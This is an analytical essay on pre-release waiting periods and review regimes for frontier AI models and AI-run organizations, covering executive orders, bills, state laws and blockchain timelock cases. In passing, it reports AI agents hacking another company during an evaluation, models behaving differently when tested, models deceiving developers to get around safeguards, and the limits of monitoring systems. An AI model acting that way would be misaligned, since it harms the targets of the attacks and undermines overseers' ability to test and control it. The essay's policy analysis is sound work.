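A section of Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required officials to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers could provide access "for a period of up to 30 days" before releasing a model to "other trusted partners". Another clause barred officials from using the section to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement without support in a statute, so the clause gave up little authority.

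The public may wait longer than 30 days for a model. The government gets access before trusted partners do, and the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does.

### A gate with a secret trigger

The order borrows the length of a merger waiting period but little else.

| | Merger waiting period | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Published size threshold | Classified test of hacking ability |
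| Length | 30 days, more after a second request | Up to 30 days |
| Approval needed | No | No |
| Penalty for going ahead early | Up to $53,088 a day | None |
| How the government can stop the act | Ask a court | No power in the order |

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies but has no public rule to consult. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government could publish the abilities that trigger a review and still keep its tests secret. Encryption export rules have long worked this way, with published key lengths that companies can check their own products against.

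A threshold based on the computing used to train a model would be easier to predict. An earlier US federal rule set it at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. De Mooy would use such a number only as a first screen, because developers can find more efficient methods or add abilities after the main training. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, then in two years developers could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today with a quarter of the computing, well below the US threshold.

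On 3 August an official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework on time, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies saw the rules in advance, while open-source developers mostly did not.

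The framework reportedly exempts open models, which anyone can download and run, but outsiders can't confirm this without the text. Such an exemption would be a serious gap, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but can't take back copies that other people have downloaded.

The order doesn't penalize developers who stay out. They may still be less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. The order also lets participating developers decide when to release their models, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, published the day Trump signed the order. Ten days later, the government showed that it had other ways to control access to a model.

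### Anthropic's suspension and OpenAI's limited preview

On 12 June the Department of Commerce told Anthropic in a confidential letter that the company needed an export license to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

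De Mooy puts the shutdown at 19 days, while other accounts give 18. The figures are consistent if the models came back on 30 June and De Mooy counted both the first and last days.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis was weak. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

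The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on a huge number of such answers. But its rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished computer program as a release, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the program's source code. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

Three days after that suit, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, 12 days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

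Conner treats the two cases as one policy in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, where he works. He argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only" because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. He accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that the president can now favor one company over another in secret, without clear authority from Congress.

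Two cases in one month aren't enough to show that a licensing system exists, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. Still, a developer that has just seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks has good reason to accept a 12-day delay. The order has no penalty, but the threat of an export letter could serve as one.

The two cases also differed in timing, since OpenAI held back a model that the public had not yet used, while Anthropic had to withdraw one that customers already relied on. De Mooy notes that customers had no warning that the government could cut off a supplier they depended on, and no published process for restoring access. A wait before release would at least have spared customers the loss of a model they were already using.

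### Bills that would make review compulsory

The proposal closest to a merger waiting period is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment.

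If the government misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead. This deemed approval would protect developers from endless review, but a model could reach the public because the NSA was too busy to review it in time. Another 43-day government shutdown, like the one in 2025, would use up the first 30 days and 13 days of the extension unless the law exempted the reviewers or paused the clock. De Mooy also favors release by default, and would require officials who wanted to hold a model longer to name a legal authority and give their reasons.

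Other proposals differ mainly in who could stop a model and on what grounds:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its recommendations | Before release | Release allowed |
| Frontier Act | Commerce secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Work continues |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | Before development and before deployment | Act stays forbidden |
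| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Near-term risk of a major disaster | Release allowed |

The Frontier Act would also require audits of large developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's superintelligence bill is the only one of the four that amounts to pre-clearance. It would permanently ban systems that surpass people at most intellectual tasks, require government approval for other advanced models, and punish some reckless violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

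Anthropic's draft is much narrower. A judge could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that no other federal agency could suspend the model. That rule would have protected Anthropic from a letter like the one it received in June.

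Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November and want to regulate AI, but according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

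President Trump has preferred voluntary promises. In September six companies signed his White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which relies on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees and requires no waiting period before release. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

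### Could AI have its own FDA?

A review of 30 or 60 days depends on officials knowing what to look for. Under a stricter system modeled on drug approval, a developer would have to prove its model safe before selling it. Daniel Carpenter, who led the 2008 study of FDA deadlines, and Carson Ezell examined this idea in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as required experiments combined with a government license that depends at least partly on the results.

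Carpenter and Ezell think a simple copy of the FDA would fit AI badly. A pill has a fixed formula, but developers can retrain a model and customers can connect it to new tools, so it is hard to define the product that the regulator approves. Nobody can list all the ways a model might cause harm or estimate how likely each one is. Several companies may also share responsibility, and harm from one model can spread far beyond the people who use it. They don't reject approval regulation altogether, but they expect regulators to learn from milder rules and better tests first.

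In *Certified Safe* (2024), Cole Salvador proposed a more detailed scheme for the largest AI projects. A developer would need permission before a large training run and again before deployment, and regulators would keep monitoring the model afterward. Salvador names several problems that could defeat the scheme, including developers who deploy without permission, unreliable experiments and the difficulty of deciding what developers must prove about a model.

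The most serious of these objections is that there is no agreed test. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a model behaves dangerously in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks of some kind, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Software could run those tests in hours, whereas a drug trial might need years to follow the same number of patients.

But the result would hold only for tasks like those tested. If the model behaves differently when it detects a test, or if criminals use it in ways the testers did not imagine, another 30,000 tests of the same kind would add little. A longer wait would help only if officials used it to run new kinds of tests or to watch a limited group of users.

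Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) raised another objection, warning that limits on release could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The danger depends heavily on the kind of limit. A developer can plan for a known 30-day wait, and the delay does it little harm if it leads its rivals by several months. A sudden ban on foreign users is more damaging, because those customers can turn to Chinese models and may not come back.

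Secrecy makes the other problems worse. A developer can't easily appeal a decision when it doesn't know the standard, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. De Mooy reports that roughly 100 organizations have early access to new models and that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. She would let officials keep technical findings secret but have them publish yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

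If courts treated a model or its answers as protected speech, they would probably uphold a compulsory licensing law only if it had clear standards, quick decisions and a way to appeal to a judge.

### What the developer can do during the wait

A drug company gets little benefit from a drug it may not sell, but an AI developer can immediately use a new model to write code, run experiments and help build the next one. The executive order doesn't restrict this internal use, because the 30 days matter only when the developer wants to share the model with outsiders.

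Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March, uses it to help build a successor, and finishes the successor on 1 June. If the government reviews each model for 30 days before release, the first comes out on 31 March and the second on 1 July. The developer loses a month of sales each time, but it still finishes the second model on 1 June unless it needed revenue or customer feedback from the first to build it. The review also puts competitors and the public a month further behind the developer.

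A wait before release also does not prevent harm from a company's internal use of its models, which can occur without any customer using them. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. According to the testing organization METR, the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time.

In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for compulsory, independent evaluations of AI models. They said recent incidents showed the need to examine models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", and complained that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

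Salvador's scheme would require developers to get permission earlier, before a large training run. But officials would have to judge a model that did not exist yet, based on the developer's plans and the record of earlier models. They could instead require a review before a company gives a finished model access to the internet or to the model's own training code. This rule would be harder to enforce than one on public releases, which anyone can see, because officials would need logs or inspectors to see what happens inside the company.

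### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require developers to report some risks from these models, but neither law makes a developer wait for a review. Both put their heaviest duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
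| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

New York's deadline gives officials a better chance to respond while an incident is still going on. California has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but its definition of a serious incident leaves out some worrying events. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards can also count. An attack on another company's computers might therefore not have to be reported if it injured nobody.

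Congress could also override these laws. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would do so and let the federal government block unsafe models. Some of developers' duties covering internal use would no longer apply, and whether the federal law imposed others would depend on how it defined a release.

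California's law requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from their own use of their models. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these internal risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. On the three-month schedule, a company could start using a new model internally the day after sending one summary, almost three months before the next was due.

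## Whether fixed delays slow organizations that act continuously and in parallel

A 30-day wait lasts as long for an organization that works at a hundred times human speed as for one that works through committees. How much the wait slows the faster organization depends on how many projects it can run at once and what it can do in the meantime.

### One project

Suppose a project needs 300 days of human work and has to pass two 30-day waits, one after the other. It takes 360 days in all. If an AI-run organization did the work ten times as fast, the work would take 30 days, but the waits would still take 60. In general, if a project needs A days of human work, the organization works s times as fast as people, and the project must pass G successive waits of W days each:

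total time = A/s + G × W

| Speed-up (s) | Days of work | Days of waiting | Total days | Share spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 60 | 360 | 17% |
| 2 | 150 | 60 | 210 | 29% |
| 10 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 67% |
| 100 | 3 | 60 | 63 | 95% |

No speed-up can bring the total below 60 days. At 100 times human speed, the organization would finish in three days without the waits, but with them it takes 63 days, or 21 times as long. The same waits lengthen the human-run project by only a fifth.

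But the fast organization still finishes in 63 days, almost six times as fast as the human-run organization's 360. Each wait would have to last about 179 days to slow the fast organization to 360 days, and the human-run organization would then need 657 days under the same rule. Waits that ordinary organizations can tolerate set a minimum length for a fast project, but they don't slow it to a human pace.

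The formula also assumes that the second wait can't start until the first has ended. If the organization could start both on the same day, it would finish in about 33 days. Merger reviews in different countries overlap like this, as Microsoft's did. Drug trial phases mostly don't overlap, because a company needs the results of one phase to design the next.

Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. When only part of a job gets faster, the rest soon takes up most of the time. The Decoder reported in June 2026 that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. Faster staff or software would not shorten some delays. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic conceded that even an AI that improves itself could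 not find out what a drug does over decades of use, or hold elections earlier than a constitution allows.

A 100-fold speed-up is far beyond anything outsiders have measured. After studying Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewing staff, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR ruled out growth in computing power as the cause and guessed that most of the gain came from the use of AI. METR's team had some disagreements, and the gain may not extend to messier work that software can't grade. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up its research but found it "hard to say exactly how much," according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic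 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was already using AI a year earlier, so the speed-up over unaided people could be larger.

Researchers also disagree about how many times as productive people must become for a whole project to move twice as fast. Anthropic suggested roughly 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of five times. The value of s for a real organization is therefore quite uncertain. If it is now about 2, the project in the table takes 210 days, and the waits make up less than a third of that.

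### Ten filings a day

An organization with many independent projects loses much less. Suppose it files ten acts a day, each with a 30-day wait. It completes nothing in the first month and ten acts a day after that. In its first year it completes 3,350 acts instead of 3,650, and in each later year it completes the full 3,650.

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives the number of acts waiting at any time:

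pending acts = filings per day × days of waiting

An organization that files ten acts a day under a 30-day wait has 300 pending and completes ten a day. Doubling the wait would raise the number pending to 600, but the organization would still complete ten a day. Executives have similarly signed overlapping trading plans so that one came due every week. In a roll-up of clinics, a month's wait on each purchase would delay the first by a month without reducing the number of clinics the buyer ended up with.

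A fixed wait therefore limits latency, the time one act takes from start to finish, but leaves throughput, the number of acts completed in a year, almost untouched. To limit throughput, a rule can cap how many acts an organization may have pending. If the cap is five and the wait is 30 days, the organization can complete five acts every 30 days, or about 61 a year:

most acts completed per day = cap ÷ days of waiting

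| Rule | Acts pending | Acts completed in a full year |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 0 | 3,650 |
| 30-day wait | 300 | 3,650 |
| 60-day wait | 600 | 3,650 |
| 30-day wait, cap of five | 5 | About 61 |
| 60-day wait, cap of five | 5 | About 30 |

With a cap, doubling the wait halves an organization's output. The organization in the table would have to give up more than 98% of the acts it wanted to carry out, so it would presumably file only those it valued most. A cap would also protect reviewers from overload. Twenty organizations with a cap of five each could file at most about 100 acts a month in total, which is as many as the agency in the earlier example could review properly.

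Caps have drawbacks too. Under pre-clearance, an act counts against the cap until the authority decides. If decisions took 300 days, a cap of five pending acts would allow only about six acts a year, and a slow agency could nearly shut down an organization without refusing it anything. A cap would also be harsh on a company whose ten daily acts are harmless, such as small product changes.

Like a limit on filings, a cap would have to cover a whole corporate group. An organization could still get around it by putting fifty acts into one filing, so the authority would also need to limit the total size of pending acts. With a 30-day wait and a limit of $50 million in pending purchases, an organization could buy at most about $608 million a year, however it divided the purchases.

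Parallel filing helps only when the acts don't depend on one another. If an organization needs the result of each act before it can choose the next, ten acts with 30-day waits take at least 300 days. A drug company that must finish one trial before designing the next faces this limit, while a company buying unrelated clinics can file for all of them at once.

### What can happen in thirty days

The organization can also keep doing any work that the waiting period doesn't block. At 50 times human speed, it could do 1,500 days, or about four years, of human work during a 30-day wait, while the officials reviewing its plan have about 21 working days. It could use the wait to check its plan, which would be a good result. It could also prepare a reply to every objection officials might raise, finish its next three projects, or look for a legal form that has no waiting period.

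A longer wait does not narrow this gap. Sixty days would give the officials twice as long to review the plan, but it would also give the organization eight years' worth of preparation. The officials would do better to impose the wait before an earlier step, or to require the organization to carry out the same act they reviewed. If it could revise its plan throughout the wait, they might spend a month reviewing a version it had abandoned on the second day. A material change should therefore restart the wait, unless officials have cleared that kind of change in advance, as the FDA does for some medical software.

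So far, AI seems to have increased the amount of work done in parallel more than the speed of any single project. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Over a 30-day wait, they would put in 900,000 agent-days, or nearly 2,500 agent-years. An agent-year isn't equivalent to a year of human work, since an agent may repeat another's work or produce something useless. The company's measured progress has roughly doubled, which is a small gain for so many agents.

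Figures for code show the same gap between output and speed. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) calculated that each researcher's effective output had therefore at least doubled, assuming the new code was as good and concise as the old. The gain could be larger if AI also helped with tasks other than coding.

An organization that acts continuously and in parallel could have thousands of agents working on other things while one action was on hold, so the wait would leave very little of the organization idle.

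### Acts too small to delay

A waiting period requires an act that officials can recognize and count, such as a merger or a product launch. But an AI system that runs a business makes thousands of small decisions, and the harm may come from their combined effect.

The EU's AI Act assumes that developers can draw a clear boundary around a system when they deploy it, and that the system's risks stay fairly stable afterward. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that these assumptions become unreliable for agents that plan and adapt over long sequences of actions, and that occasional checks don't equip regulators to intervene.

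Their opening example is a small office vending machine that Anthropic let its Claude model run in 2025. Over a month, the model repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked, and the business lost money. An improved version did better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

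A one-day wait on unusual purchases would probably have caught the PlayStation and the fish, but it would have missed the metal cubes, because each sale was small and ordinary. A better rule for the cubes would add up the losses and stop further discounts once the total passed, say, $100, until a person had looked at the accounts. Some countries apply the same remedy to roll-ups by counting a buyer's purchases together.

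Anthropic already imposes something like a brief waiting period on its own agents. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. In August the monitor analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews activity afterward and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person each week.

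People couldn't do the first check because, at one minute per decision, a billion decisions would take nearly 17 million hours, or the full working month of about 100,000 reviewers. The automated check is practical because it is quick, but it can stop only what the monitor recognizes. Anthropic's figures don't include how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

A much longer delay on each action would slow individual tasks, but the company could make up the lost output by running more agents. If all those decisions came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. If every decision then had to wait an hour, a task with 100 successive decisions would take more than four days instead of about two hours, and extra agents would not shorten it. To restore its total output, the company would need about 46 times as many agents, or 1.4 million. Waiting agents need little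 computing power, so this might cost much less than 46 times as much. A limit on the number of agents would prevent this, much as a cap on pending acts does.

### Luuk's simulation of authorization delays

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) tests whether official delays hold back a highly intelligent system more than an ordinary one. It simulates agents that make progress by testing hypotheses. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, argues that what a system can access and do matters more for safety than how intelligent it is.

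In the simulation, an agent faces 100 hypotheses that might lead to progress and, in the harder cases, another 900 that can't. It has to confirm some before it can test others. At each step, the highly intelligent agent picks the most useful hypothesis available 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. The ordinary agent picks the most useful one only 10% of the time. Each test takes both agents the same amount of time, so the intelligent agent finishes sooner only by wasting fewer tests. When useful hypotheses are very rare, it can finish at most about nine times as fast as the ordinary agent, which is the ratio of 90% to 10%.

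Luuk then put authorization delays on ten of the hypotheses that had the most others depending on them. In the digital case, a normal test takes one unit of time and one that needs authorization takes 20. In the physical case, which represents laboratory work, a normal test takes 100 units and one that needs authorization takes 500. The table gives the average time, over 100 runs, that each agent took to make all the progress open to it.

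| Case | Ordinary agent | Highly intelligent agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no delays | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, no delays | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

Luuk concludes that delays slow the more intelligent agent disproportionately, because it spends so little time on anything else. This is true in relative terms, since the delays in the digital case made the intelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary one 1.6 times as long. But the ordinary agent lost more time, about 56 units compared with 41. The result is close to what A/s + GW predicts. A gated test, meaning one that needs authorization, takes 19 units longer than a normal one, so the intelligent agent's 41 extra units are roughly what two gates would add, and adding a similar amount to a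 short time and a long one brings their ratio closer to 1.

The agents in this model test one hypothesis at a time. While an agent waits for an authorization, it can't test anything else or wait for a second authorization. A real organization could do both. If the intelligent agent faced two independent gates and could wait for both at once while it kept testing, it might finish in 20 to 30 units instead of 51.5. Luuk's agent ranks hypotheses by benefit per unit of time, so it puts off the slow gated ones until it has little else to do. An organization that could work while it waited would apply for those authorizations first.

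Luuk answers a similar objection about parallel experiments. Running many at once raises throughput, he writes, but often can't make the few most important tests finish sooner, because they take a long time or depend on earlier results. Large numbers of experiments also need resources and permissions that a regulator can restrict. This is a good reply for a single long chain of discoveries, but it doesn't help with an organization that does harm through hundreds of independent acts.

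The simulation has other limits, most of which Luuk states. It uses no data from real AI systems, and it leaves out competition between developers and discoveries made by reasoning alone. It also keeps the length of each test fixed, although an intelligent system might invent better instruments and test faster. No agent in the model can bypass a gate, and Luuk accepts that delays won't stop a system that bypasses them and acts before anyone responds. He thinks this danger is greatest in purely digital settings, such as financial transfers, and recommends physical keys and approval by more than one person.

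### Compound: the wait that held up a repair

Some blockchain organizations already use software to enforce waiting periods, so nobody can complete a change early. In a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), token holders vote on proposals, and software carries out the ones that pass. A DAO can add a timelock, code that delays an approved change before it takes effect. *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* (2023) examined ten DAOs and found timelocks in three, including a 48-hour one at Compound and a seven-day one at MolochDAO. BitDAO had borrowed Compound's voting system but had no timelock.

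Compound lets people lend and borrow cryptocurrency and rewards them with its own token, COMP. Its vote and timelock together take at least seven days. According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, the process was meant to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code and to take the main decisions away from the company that built Compound.

On 29 September 2021, a change to Compound's token rewards took effect after a vote of 729,781 to 0. An error in it let some users claim far too many tokens. Within hours they had claimed about 168,000, worth around $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said there were "no admin controls or community tools" that could turn the rewards off. Any correction had to go through the same seven-day process.

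Members wrote a stopgap and submitted it within hours. This was close to the extreme case of A/s + GW, in which almost all the time is spent waiting. The losses grew during the wait. Leshner first put the worst case at 280,000 tokens. CoinMarketCap reported that he later raised it to 490,000, and that users had taken 354,000 by 3 October and had returned 117,000 of those.

The wait did reveal that the stopgap would have broken other services that relied on Compound's rewards. Its author canceled it on 6 October, after the vote. A second repair passed the next day and took effect on 8 October, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), though Blockworks puts it a day later. The second proposal must have started its seven days before the first one ended. If members had waited for the first to fail before filing the second, they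 could not have finished before 13 October, so filing in parallel saved at least four days.

Users eventually returned 163,000 tokens and left another 130,000 unclaimed, but they kept about 200,000, worth some $60 million at the time. Nobody found the error during the original vote and waiting period, and Compound's mandatory delay then held up the correction.

A better design would let someone stop a payment immediately while new rules still had to wait. IEX similarly delays traders' orders but not its own repricing. One Compound member proposed a way for the community to reverse a faulty change. Such a power would need limits, because whoever held it could also block the organization for selfish reasons. For an AI-run organization, the exception could cover only a pause or a return to the last approved version. If any change labeled a repair could skip the wait, the organization would have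 a strong reason to label its plans repairs.

### Beanstalk: a day's notice that nobody used

Beanstalk, which issued a cryptocurrency meant to hold a steady value, made proposals wait 24 hours after publication before a large majority could put them into effect. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a harmful proposal disguised as a donation to Ukraine. It was public for the whole day. Beanstalk's developers noticed it and found it "very strange" but did not realize an attack was under way, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*. The proposal then passed, and the attacker took $182 million in cryptocurrency, as Morris (2022) reported in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*.

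The wait also came at the wrong point. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) attributes the failure to the lack of an effective delay after the vote. Beanstalk's safeguards were designed on the assumption that gaining votes, using them and carrying out the decision would happen one after another, with time for people to react in between, but software could do all three almost at once. A regulator writing a rule for AI-run organizations could make the same mistake by assuming that a board decision, a contract and a payment would fall on different days.

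A delay after the vote would have let Beanstalk's members see that someone had suddenly gained control, a much clearer warning than an odd proposal. They would still have needed someone who could read the code and had the power to block the proposal. A merger waiting period gives agency staff the job of reading each filing, and they can ask a court to stop the deal. Beanstalk published its proposal to everyone and left it to chance whether anyone would act.
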